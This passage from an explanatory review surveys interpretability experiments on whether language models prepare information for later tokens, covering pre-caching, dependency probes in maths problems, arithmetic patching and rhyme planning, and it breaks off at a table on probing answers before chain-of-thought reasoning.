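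In one test, models saw ten random letters from an alphabet of three and then had to give the letter that had most often followed A. Marking each letter that comes after an A as it arrives helps with the answer but not with predicting the next random letter. Ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic models 76%. In an easier version, the answer was the most frequent letter, and myopic models got 100% because they could do all the counting at the last position. Pre-caching mattered only when the answer took two steps in sequence and the model had to do one of them early.

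They also trained a small transformer on moves in the board game Othello, like the Othello-GPT experiment that Yetman discusses. The model represented even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less reliably than the squares that do. For the squares that don't affect the next legal moves, the direct source contributed nothing measurable, pre-caching contributed a little (a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale), and shared weights contributed more (2.93 to 9.91). This was a single training run, but it suggests that a model can represent a situation fairly completely mostly because it reuses the same weights at every position.

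On simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues' myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and their ordinary models 2.53. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found, but the two are not comparable because Rofin and colleagues used much smaller models and a stricter form of myopic training. Wu and colleagues block corrections at the earlier hidden states, so the weights that turn those states into keys and values still learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues block corrections after the model has computed the keys and values, so those weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from the models being worse at reading earlier positions, rather than from a lack of anything prepared there.

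The probe results for those small models are easier to interpret. The probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, so simple grammar doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The exception was information about how far into the story a passage came, which in the middle layers was due more to pre-caching than to direct use.

### Look-ahead in Gemma 2

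Retraining a large model to trace its features would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues used a causal test. They took some 14,500 features from one middle layer, removed each in turn at a position where it was strongly active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

*Q* = total change in predictions at later positions ÷ change in the prediction of the next token

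A feature with a high *Q* has most of its effect later, as a pre-cached feature would. A feature for the article "An" had a *Q* of 0.011, which fits the evidence that models choose between "a" and "an" at the present word. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a *Q* of about 13,700. Features for code and formal structure were common among both the highest and lowest values.

They then tested whether high-*Q* features let a probe forecast coming words, as in the Future Lens experiments. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state, and checked which features it relied on. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, the map should have relied on high-*Q* features. But its reliance on a feature correlated negatively with *Q* at every distance. The map relied more on features that help predict the next token, which Rofin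 and colleagues call strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

This experiment is strong evidence only about the source of short-range word forecasts. A readable forecast of the word after next is no longer a good reason to believe that a model prepares on purpose. But the experiment also found many features that mostly affect later predictions, and it's not surprising that a map trained to predict upcoming words makes little use of them. A feature that records "inside a class definition" can affect the next fifty predictions without identifying any particular word. If a model pre-caches facts about a document for later questions, those facts might look more like this kind of feature than like a forecast.

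### Competition for the same hidden state

Some recent work fits the breadcrumbs explanation less well. If the hidden state that best predicts the next token were also the best one to leave for later tokens, the separate positions in Monea and colleagues' transformer would help only by adding computation. But separation lowered the loss by a further 0.019 to 0.021 at every size, compared with a version that had only the added computation.

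Monea and colleagues also tracked gradients over much longer distances than Wu and colleagues did. In the separated design, the positions that supply lasting keys and values received more gradient from the loss at later tokens than positions in an ordinary transformer did, at every distance up to 512 tokens. The model also used what those positions stored. When Monea and colleagues let it read only the last 64 of them, its loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the unseparated version's.

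This contradicts Wu and colleagues less clearly than it first seems to. Separation gained about 0.02, as did GPT-2 when it no longer had to help later positions. The experiments used different text and lengths, so the match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest real competition on a small scale. The benefit of separation also stayed flat from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, while the total advantage over an ordinary transformer grew from 0.042 to 0.068, so the growth came from the extra computation. Larger models could rely more on pre-cached results, as the Pythia trend suggests, without giving up more accuracy on the next token.

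*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes a bolder claim, describing "deliberate allocation of capacity toward future outputs". It measured how strongly a model's computation over a prompt is statistically linked to its later decisions. The link faded quickly with distance on strings from an artificial grammar, but persisted or even grew on a path-finding task. This is good evidence that look-ahead depends on the task, but poor evidence that the allocation is deliberate, because breadcrumbs (by-products of computing the current token that happen to help later) would produce the same link.

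### What "on purpose" means for a network

Wu and colleagues had reason to put "deliberately" in quotation marks, because people mean different things when they say a model looks ahead. janus distinguished three. First, a model may consider the future because the present word depends on it, as when it chooses between "a" and "an", or settles on a coming word early, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Second, training may shape its hidden states to help later predictions. Third, it may choose words that make the text after them easier to predict. Training on fixed text doesn't reward the third kind, because the words that follow are the same whatever the model predicted. Reinforcement learning can reward it, because it scores text the model wrote.

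Pre-caching is the second of janus's senses. Saying that a model prepared the 8 on purpose means that the 8 would be absent, or less clear, if losses at later positions had not trained that position. This is a claim about how the model was trained. It doesn't imply that the model had an intention, or that preparing the 8 made it worse at anything else.

Even this modest sense of preparation is hard to establish from a finished model. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse when interpreting a probe result: that a hidden state contains information about a possible future, that the model worked that future out, and that the information affects what the model does. Sion used probes on a language model's hidden states to try to identify the route it had not chosen in a text-based maze. In an early version, a probe that could identify the chosen route could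 infer the other by elimination. After Sion fixed this, accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no representation of the other route, because one kind of probe might miss it.

### An answer or a reusable result

Suppose that someone did settle, for a particular model, which of its preparation was on purpose. That would still leave open whether it had prepared answers or something more general, because either hypothesis allows both:

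| | Finished answer | Reusable result |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadcrumb** | The story continues "together they have", so the model computes 23 for the next word | The story continues "so Ben has", so the model computes 8 for the next word |
| **Pre-cached** | The model computes 23 at the end of the story because questions about the total often follow | The model computes 8 at the end of Ben's sentence because many later questions need it |

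Under pre-caching, the mix of questions in training affects which kind of preparation the model learns. If half the questions ask for the total, the loss on later tokens strongly favours computing 23. If the questions are varied, the loss gives relatively more weight to computing 8 and 11, because many answers use them.

The sine task does give a clear result on this point, but only because of how the task works. The model stored sines, which were reusable because each could enter up to ten different sums. But no later position can read the output of the second layer, so the model had no practical way to store finished sums instead.

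The evidence is less clear outside artificial tasks. janus points to earlier research in which models recalled facts about a name as soon as it appeared, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, although the next word was almost certainly "is". The location could help answer many questions, so recalling it looks like reusable preparation. janus interprets this as work for later positions, but it might equally come from shared weights, if the model learned to recall locations where the next word was the name of a city. The location is also the complete answer to one very common question, so the model may be storing that answer. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the questions that follow a text, whereas Wu and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues mainly changed how the model learns.

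## Working something out before the question or only once it arrives

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems, then changed the question about a text while keeping the text the same. They also examined the models' hidden states after the problem but before the question. They report that the models had already worked out which quantities depend on which "before any question is asked", even for quantities the answer does not need. If that is right, it is a fairly pure case of preparing for the task, because knowing the dependencies helps with any question about the problem.

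### Problems with a known structure

Ye and colleagues generated all the training text themselves to avoid the risk that it contained the test problems. Their main model uses the GPT-2 design with a newer way of encoding positions. It has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each.

Each problem begins as a dependency graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities calculated from it. In one example, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Each film studio also has 12 more school daypacks than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios. The question is how many backpacks Central High has. Arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 22, so Central High has 7 film studios rather than 30. Each film studio has 22 backpacks,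 and 7 × 22 wraps round to 16. Two further sentences, about a school called Riverview High, don't affect the answer.

The generator shuffles the sentences, so a quantity can appear before the ones it depends on. It then adds a solution that contains only the necessary steps, in an order that works. Some models trained on problems that end with the question, and others on problems that begin with it.

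To rule out memorised solutions, Ye and colleagues tested a model on solution templates kept out of its training. A template records which steps of a solution use the results of which others, leaving out the numbers and names. Problems with 15 arithmetic operations have at least 7 billion templates. A fixed calculation sorted all templates into 23 groups, 17 for training and six for testing. The model, trained on problems of up to 15 operations, got every step right in about 99% of the 15-operation test problems. It also solved 92% of problems with 20 operations and 78% with 23, all longer than its training problems. On the scale of novelty set out earlier, these problems are new documents but the same type of question, since each asks how many of one thing another thing has.

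### What the shortest solution requires

Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels of skill. A model with level-0 skill calculates everything it can until it reaches the answer. With level-1 skill, it calculates only what the question needs. With level-2 skill, it has also worked out the dependencies between all pairs of quantities, whether or not the question needs them.

On ordinary test problems, the models' correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps, which is level-1 behaviour. This implies some hidden work, because the first sentence of a shortest solution must name a quantity that the answer needs and that the model can calculate immediately. When the question comes last, the model must identify the needed quantities either during the question's few words or before them.

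To find out which, Ye and colleagues needed a probe that works for any pair of quantities, although the quantities differ from problem to problem. Their solution was to give the probe the names:

1. They cut the text off after the last sentence of the problem, so the question never appears.
2. They appended the names of two quantities, A and B, between special markers.
3. They ran this text through the model and took the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker.
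4. They trained a linear classifier to predict from that state whether A depends on B, either directly or through other quantities.

The markers were new to the model, so the probe also includes a small trained adjustment to the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The adjustment can shift these vectors along only eight directions, out of a possible 768. The rest of the model stays frozen. As a control, Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a transformer with random weights, and it did clearly worse.

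In about 83% of pairs A does not depend on B, so a probe that always answers "no" would be right about 83% of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore also report accuracy separately for dependent and independent pairs. The evidence for level-2 skill is that, in 15-operation problems where the answer did not need A, the probe classified 99.5% of dependent pairs and 99.4% of independent pairs correctly.

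### Naming two quantities is also a question

However, the names come after the problem, and appending them amounts to asking whether A depends on B. The model processes the names through all 12 layers and can read the whole problem at each layer, so it might find the dependency only after the names appear.

With only eight directions and a linear classifier, the probe is too simple to have learned this search itself, even after 100,000 training steps. But the frozen layers may already be able to do it, because the model has to find the quantities that another depends on whenever a solution reaches a phrase such as "Define Central High's Film Studio as". The adjustment might only need to make the appended names trigger the same computation. The random model has no such computation, so it would fail whether a trained model does the work early or late. The control therefore shows that the ability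 came from training, but not when the model uses it.

Another of Ye and colleagues' results suggests that some work happens only after the question arrives. They probed every layer of a 20-layer model for whether the question needs a given quantity. The early layers identified quantities close to the one in the question, and only deeper layers identified those several steps away. This looks like the model tracing dependencies back from the question one step at a time. If it had worked out every dependency before the question, distance should matter less.

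Results from the models trained with the question first are a further reason for doubt. These models had the question before they read any of the problem, so they had no need to work out what an irrelevant quantity depends on. Yet the probe still classified 98.4% of dependent pairs correctly when A was irrelevant. The dependencies may be a by-product of shared weights, like some of the features that Rofin and colleagues traced, or the model may work them out when the names arrive. Neither would be preparation for a range of possible questions.

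On the other hand, a model trained with the question last can benefit from early work. Before the question arrives, the model can't reliably predict which steps the solution will need, and afterwards it has only a few positions in which to identify them. Training on the solutions should therefore reward pre-caching the dependencies, even though Ye and colleagues call level-2 skill unnecessary for fitting the training data because the solutions contain only needed steps.

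The cautious conclusion is that a trained model can report a dependency almost immediately after reading a problem, although it was never trained to do so. Its hidden states over the problem may hold all the dependencies, or only those each sentence states directly, with the model working out the rest when it reads the appended names. Blocking attention from the names to the problem in the first several layers would help to distinguish these cases, because the remaining layers could not follow a long chain of dependencies. Even if the hidden states hold all the dependencies, these are relations within the problem rather than computed results.

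### A different question about the same problem

The re-asked test bears more directly on whether these models prepare for particular questions. The test depends on how the generator builds a problem. The generator first chooses the quantity that the question will ask about, then arranges other quantities so that all of them lead to it, and only then adds irrelevant ones. The question is therefore likely to be about the quantity at the end of the longest chain of dependencies, and a model trained on millions of such problems could learn to guess it from the text.

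Ye and colleagues made each re-asked problem by keeping the problem text and randomly choosing a new quantity for the question to ask about. They probed the models after both the problem and the question, to test whether the models' internal states encoded which quantities the answer needs. The figures for 21-operation problems come from models trained on larger problems.

| Problem | Place of the question | Probe accuracy, original question | Probe accuracy, re-asked | Fall in points |
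|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 operations | last | 99.8% | 93.4% | 6.4 |
| 15 operations | first | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 |
| 21 operations | last | 99.6% | 89.6% | 10.0 |
| 21 operations | first | 99.8% | 96.6% | 3.2 |

When the question comes first, the model doesn't have to guess it, so the drop in accuracy measures the effect of the unfamiliar combination of problem and question alone. The extra drop when the question comes last, 5 points at 15 operations, is what we would expect if the model had partly prepared for the usual question and then received a different one.

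That reading is an inference, and the result has other possible explanations. Ye and colleagues re-asked problems to provoke mistakes they could study. When the question comes last, the model has fewer positions in which to sort out the needed quantities, so anything unfamiliar may do more damage. The probe was trained on ordinary problems, so it could have learned to rely on the clue in the text. Re-asking also changes how hard the question is. The original question needs every operation the generator planned, and a new one is likely to need fewer. This may be why, on 23-operation problems with the question last, accuracy rose slightly with re-asking, from 94.7% to 95.9%.

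The same gap also doesn't appear in the models' written solutions. On re-asked 15-operation problems, correct solutions contained an average of 0.09 unnecessary quantities when the question came last and 0.10 when it came first. If the model had prepared for the wrong question, it evidently recovered as it wrote. The probe's errors did still overlap with the model's. Of the 332 unnecessary quantities that the question-last model included, the probe had wrongly marked 68% as needed before the solution began. The re-asked test therefore gives moderate evidence that a guess about the question affects the hidden state, but little evidence that the guess harms the answer.

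### Question first or question last

Ye and colleagues also trained models of different depths, and the results show how much of the work has to be done after the question arrives. A wide four-layer model solved 72% of 21-operation problems when the question came last, while a model of the same shape solved 92% when it came first. A 20-layer model with about half as many weights solved nearly all of them in either order. A model that sees the question first can pick out what is relevant in each sentence as it reads. When the question comes last, the four-layer model seems to have prepared too little and to have too few layers to do the remaining work.

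Ok and Lee found the opposite in ordinary pretrained models, which did much worse when the question and answer options came first. Training explains part of the difference. Ye and colleagues' models saw the question-first format throughout training, whereas showing Ok and Lee's models five examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The answer options explain the rest. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%. When the options came first, repeating them after the passage recovered 8.2 points. These models seem to do much of the comparison between passage and options at the words of the options, once they have read both.

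Larger models can do the same task in two different ways, depending on whether the question comes before or after the material it asks about. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items and asked for, say, the fruit. Each attention layer has many parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. When the question came after the list, 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, encoded the criterion in their queries at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues copied these queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit into one with a different list that asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then chose the fruit from the new list. Disabling the 79 heads cut accuracy to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads made almost no difference.

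The criterion can only come from the question, but the query has to match something already stored with the list. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the keys of two items, the model picked the wrong one of the two in 78% of cases, so while reading the list it had recorded what kind of thing each item was. This record would serve a question about any category, such as fruit or vehicles, which makes it a clearer case of reusable preparation than the dependencies in school mathematics. The record did not cover every property a question might ask about. Copying the queries worked in only about half of cases when the question was about people's nationality, though about 10 points more often when earlier text had prompted the model to recall the relevant facts, and it hardly worked at all for rhymes.

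When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it read and marking the match. To test this, they replaced every item's hidden states with states from runs that had asked other questions, choosing the runs so that only one item's states came from a run in which it had been the right answer. The model then chose this item, although it matched neither of the questions in the experiment. The same replacement had little effect when the question came after the list.

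*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a similar switch in a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, preventing the answer position from reading the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the question came first, this did not lower accuracy, but preventing the answer position from reading the image lowered it by 9.6 points. In both orders, the answer depended on directly reading whichever input came second, which could already have absorbed information from the first. The effects are modest because other positions could still pass on the blocked information.

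### Where models do mental arithmetic

A list item's category doesn't depend on the question, but a sum comes up only if someone asks for it or the text leads to it. Experiments on arithmetic mostly find that the model does the calculation at the last position of the prompt, where it has to produce the answer.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes the usual test for simple addition. At a chosen layer, the test replaces the states at either the last position or all the others with states from a problem that has a different sum. If replacing only the last position's state makes the model give the other problem's sum, that position already holds the sum or everything needed to produce it.

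Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, instead removed as much of the model as they could. For sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 in Llama-3-8B, they replaced the states in nearly the first half of the 32 layers with averages over other problems, so that no number's position held information about the other numbers. For the next two layers, only the last position could read the others, and in the remaining layers it received nothing more from them. On sums of three numbers, the reduced model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. The full model may do extra computation, but it clearly doesn't need to add the first two numbers at the second number's position and store the result.

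The reduced model failed almost completely on word problems. For "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", the full model was right 99.8% of the time, and the reduced model kept only 0.5% of those answers. Positions in a story evidently have to exchange information early, perhaps to connect each number with its owner. That doesn't show that they also do the sum early. The result for bare sums doesn't carry over to stories like the one about Ann, Ben and Cara.

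Sums about days of the week follow the same pattern as bare arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a Llama model working out which day falls a given number of days after another. By layer 15, the number of days has reached the last position, and changing it there doesn't change the starting day. The starting day and the answer both appear at that position at about layer 18.

Two-step problems are a better test of preparation because they have an intermediate result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and let them write out their working. Before the working began, linear probes could read B's value with 29 to 67% accuracy, depending on the model, and A's with 18 to 26%, little better than guessing. During the working, accuracy for both rose to between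 93 and 100%. Reversing the equations, so that a model could calculate each value as it read, made little difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, probe accuracy for an extra variable that the answer didn't need never exceeded 44%.

A failed probe may have missed the value, so Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with patching, and had the model answer without writing out its working. Suppose one problem is a = 1 + b with b = 3 + 2, and another is a = 2 + b with b = 2 + 2, so both answers are 6. At every layer, Merin replaced the first problem's hidden states at the five positions between b's equation and the answer position with those from the second. If those positions carried b, the model would add the first problem's 1 to the second problem's 4 and answer 5. It did so in 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit itself, such as the 3 in "3 + 2", worked in 88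 to 90%.

The model therefore read the original digits again at the end, as late as layer 23 of 28, and didn't carry the intermediate result forward by itself. When the paired problems had different answers, the five positions still passed on the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, mostly from the equals sign just before the answer. A weak early calculation is therefore possible, but it is unlikely to happen while the model reads the problem. The test covers one model and single-digit numbers. With so few possible problems, Merin can't rule out that the model looks up the final answer from memory once it has all three digits.

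Transformers can still keep an intermediate result. Merin also trained small six-layer models on a task in which every answer needed the same combination of two earlier numbers, and all five models stored it eight tokens before they had to use it. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B does a milder version of this. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), when the model continues a number sequence, its last position copies a difference from an earlier position and adds it to the latest number. The model also had to predict the earlier numbers, so this difference could easily be a breadcrumb. In ordinary text, by contrast, few of the possible sums in a passage are asked about later, and the model can usually reread the digits.

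### When the original words are gone

If models prepare so little because they can reread the text, taking the text away should show what they did prepare. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) does this by limiting the key-value cache to the latest 512 positions. The model reads a secret code, then filler about trees and roads, then a question asking for the code. By the time the model answers, the cache no longer holds the code's own keys and values, so it can beat the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers only if later positions copied the code.

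When the code was just outside the window, accuracy ranged from 32% for the smallest Qwen model to 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. But only the last token of the prompt was unable to read the code directly. The words of the question could still read it, so the copying may have happened after the question arrived. Placing the code ten tokens outside the window is a better test, because the last nine tokens, roughly the length of the question, could not read it directly. Muse Glimmer still scored 96% and Mistral 7B 89%, against 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 25% for both Qwen models. Glimmer and Mistral must have copied the code into the states at the filler tokens, or at the latest as the question began.

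In both of these models, some or all layers can read only a limited window of recent text. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training under this limit may have taught the models to pass information forward, though two models are too few to establish this. The suggestion fits the account of pre-caching, since a loss at a later position rewards copying much more when that position can't reach the original. The models copied a single code, introduced with the words "The secret code is", which makes a question about it easy to predict.

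## Information a model holds and information it uses

Muse Glimmer had to use its copy of the secret code, because it couldn't access the original. A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information it holds. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) chose an arithmetic task simple enough to compare what probes find with what the model uses, and the two differed.

### A formula the model only seems to follow

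They trained small transformers to convert a number to another base and give one digit of the result. Each prompt contains a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. In base 7, for example, 500 is 1313, so the digit at position 2 is 3. A standard formula gives the answer in stages:

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

Here 7² is 49, 500 / 49 is about 10.2, rounding down gives 10, and dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different starting weights. The models got 99.83% right on combinations of number and base that were absent from training.

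Linear probes then seemed to show that the model was using the formula. The position of D was the best place to probe, because D came last in the test prompts and the model could use the other two inputs there. Darade and Thorat scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect. At the position of D, probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N / Bᴰ with 0.96. At a position that produces the answer, a probe on the last layer recovered the final digit with 0.94. Predicting the same quantities directly from N, B and D gave only 0.25 to 0.50, so the probes were not just picking up the inputs.

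Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on networks with their initial random weights and could already recover the formula's quantities to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score. Random layers mix their inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures evidently correlate with the quotient. Ye and colleagues' control with random weights guards against mistaking such information for something the model learned.

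To test whether the trained models used the quotient, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read at the position of D with those from another prompt. If the answer depended on a quotient stored there, replacements from a prompt with a different N should have changed it. Replacements from prompts with a different N or B never did. When D differed, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore read only the requested digit position there, although the same hidden states also contained the quotient.

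They also searched for the smallest set of attention links that would keep the model working. With about 28% of the possible links between positions, it still got 93.4% right. In this reduced model, N, B and D travelled separately and came together only at the answer positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, so the model may still follow the formula at that point.

The digit position in this task is like a question about a document, because it determines which part of the result matters. A model could prepare by converting the number to the new base before it reads the digit position, but the search found almost no sign of links that would combine the number and the base that early. However, training shuffled the order of the three inputs, so the model couldn't rely on the digit position coming last.

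### Conflicting reports about rhyme

Rhyming couplets raise the same problem with words that the model has yet to write. It can choose a rhyme early and write the line towards it, or it can write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end, which Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call improvisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Their study builds on an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended its next line with "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

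Studies of open models disagree about how common planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and report planning in all of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that planning in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters increased with size but rarely reached several words ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families. They could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from every family, but found that only Gemma-3-27B used it there.

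All three teams intervened at the end of the first line and checked whether the second line then took a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 lines with the same rhyme, such as "-ing", and did the same for another rhyme, such as "-ight". They added one and a half times the difference between the two averages at that position while the model wrote the second line. This changed the rhyme in every model when the position was the last word of the first line. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all.

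The Qwen-3 experiment instead turned down the features for the original rhyme sound and turned up those for another. The larger models then gave the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% of the time they rhymed without the change. Ma and Rui copied hidden states from a prompt that ended in a different word. After they replaced the state at "doom" with one from "dread", a model finished the second line with "heard a creaking bed".

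Across the studies, changing the state at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. But that word sets the rhyme, and altering its state has much the same effect as replacing the word in the text. A model that improvised and looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme would respond the same way.

The Qwen-3 study found a mechanism of this kind in its larger models. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which supplies the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues count a successful change at the last word as evidence of "forward planning", so their finding of planning in every model depends largely on evidence from the words between the rhymes.

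### Whether the line break matters

The line break is a better place to test whether the model prepares in advance, because information about the rhyme can be there only if the model has moved it there. The table gives the share of second lines that used the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at every layer. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

| Model | States replaced at the last word | States replaced at the line break |
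|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The smallest model showed 7% at the line break even though it barely responded at the last word, so the low figures in the right-hand column are probably noise.

In the largest model of each family, probes clearly predicted the coming rhyme word better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Ma and Rui point out that a line break that attends to the rhyme word will pick up traces of it whether or not later computation uses them. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the line break seems to have held these traces without later computation using them.

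Ma and Rui found that changing the last word in Gemma-3-27B had a strong effect in the early layers, but from about layer 30 the effect came from changing the line break instead. They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. They used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues, using a different method and far more lines, also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma-3-27B. The only other model where they found a pronounced effect was Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

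Even Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the line break. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word. The model therefore uses the copy at the line break but doesn't strictly need it.

### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

The words before the rhyme give stronger evidence of planning. For example, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the first version from the third word onwards.

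To measure this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line had been written to lead up to its rhyme, the model should produce that rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line. All 23 models did so. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own.

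The Qwen-3 experiment had a less encouraging result. It kept the first line and compared two versions of the second, one written normally and one written under steering, both without the last word. With steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme equally often after either version, so the steered wording didn't seem to make that rhyme more likely.

A difference between the two tests could explain both results. When the first line is present, the model can find a rhyme whatever the second line contains, and steering also influences the output, so a slight lean towards the rhyme in the second line's wording would be hard to detect. When the first line is removed, that lean is the only cue left. But Maar and colleagues' test may also pick up subject matter, since a line about a bird's wing makes one about singing more likely even when no rhyme is needed. Steering controls for some of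 this, though a direction averaged over lines ending in words like "night" and "light" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. The wording probably does lean towards the rhyme, weakly in small models and more strongly in large ones.

Nainani and colleagues counted a model as planning only if it had a feature that promotes one particular later word. Suppressing that feature had to change the next word and at least one word leading up to the later one, and remove the later word. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and none of its features met these conditions. Features for the sounds and for the idea of compulsion contributed, but those for "habit" itself mattered only at the last step.

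Maar and colleagues found something similar when they steered towards a single word, "light" or "night". The chance of that word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than when they steered towards a rhyme. These models seem to hold a sound, which many words would fit, more firmly than a particular word. In the apples story, the sound is closer to Ben's 8 than to the finished total.

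Nainani and colleagues also looked at short programming problems, where Gemma-2-2B did sometimes plan. One problem asks for the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. As the model was about to open the formula's first bracket, a feature was already promoting the 2 that comes later in *n* + 2. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a function that calls itself instead of using the formula, and the function failed the tests. Yet the same model improvised on similar problems, and even switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The question of whether a model plans may therefore need a separate answer for each word in each text.

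They left some cases undecided, including those where the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to it. This is a problem for research on documents, since the answer to a question about a document is very often in the document.

### The model's own answer and someone else's question

Maar and colleagues also tested short questions with more than one possible answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could be answered with an elephant or a whale. Steering the model near the end of the question, before the answer began, made it name the chosen animal more often. In all 23 models, steering also shifted the preceding article toward the one that fits that animal, "a" or "an".

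The Qwen-3 study used a comparable test, with prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had features for the coming noun. When the researchers multiplied these features by five in the cases the models had got wrong, accuracy on "an" improved sharply. So the middle-sized models had useful information about the noun but gave it too little weight. The same models would write that there "are 1 dog" left, with the right number but the wrong verb.

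A harder version of the verb test shows how limited this kind of planning can be. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B how many things were left, where the answer was 1 or 3. When the answer was 1, steering the model towards 3 changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number, which could mean that the model held only whether the answer was singular or plural. When the answer was 3, steering it towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%, which suggests that in a small share of cases the model held something closer to the number itself.

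In all these tests, the model already has a specific task. Once someone has asked how much shipments rose, it has one answer to produce and can choose its words to suit it. While it is still reading the warehouse report, it would have to prepare for many possible questions, and it has no control over which one comes. The model can start planning its answer once it has read the question, so evidence of this planning doesn't show what happened while it read the report.

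*Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that hidden states kept information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to use. Preparing for several questions would also require holding several possibilities open, but these were alternatives for the model's own next steps. The study measured only statistical links, so it can't show that the model used the alternatives.

### Answers readable before the reasoning

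Current models often write out their reasoning before answering, so researchers can look for the answer throughout a long stretch of text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models of about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They probed each model at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B. Each is the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no", so guessing would score 0.5.

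| Task | Probe score before the reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
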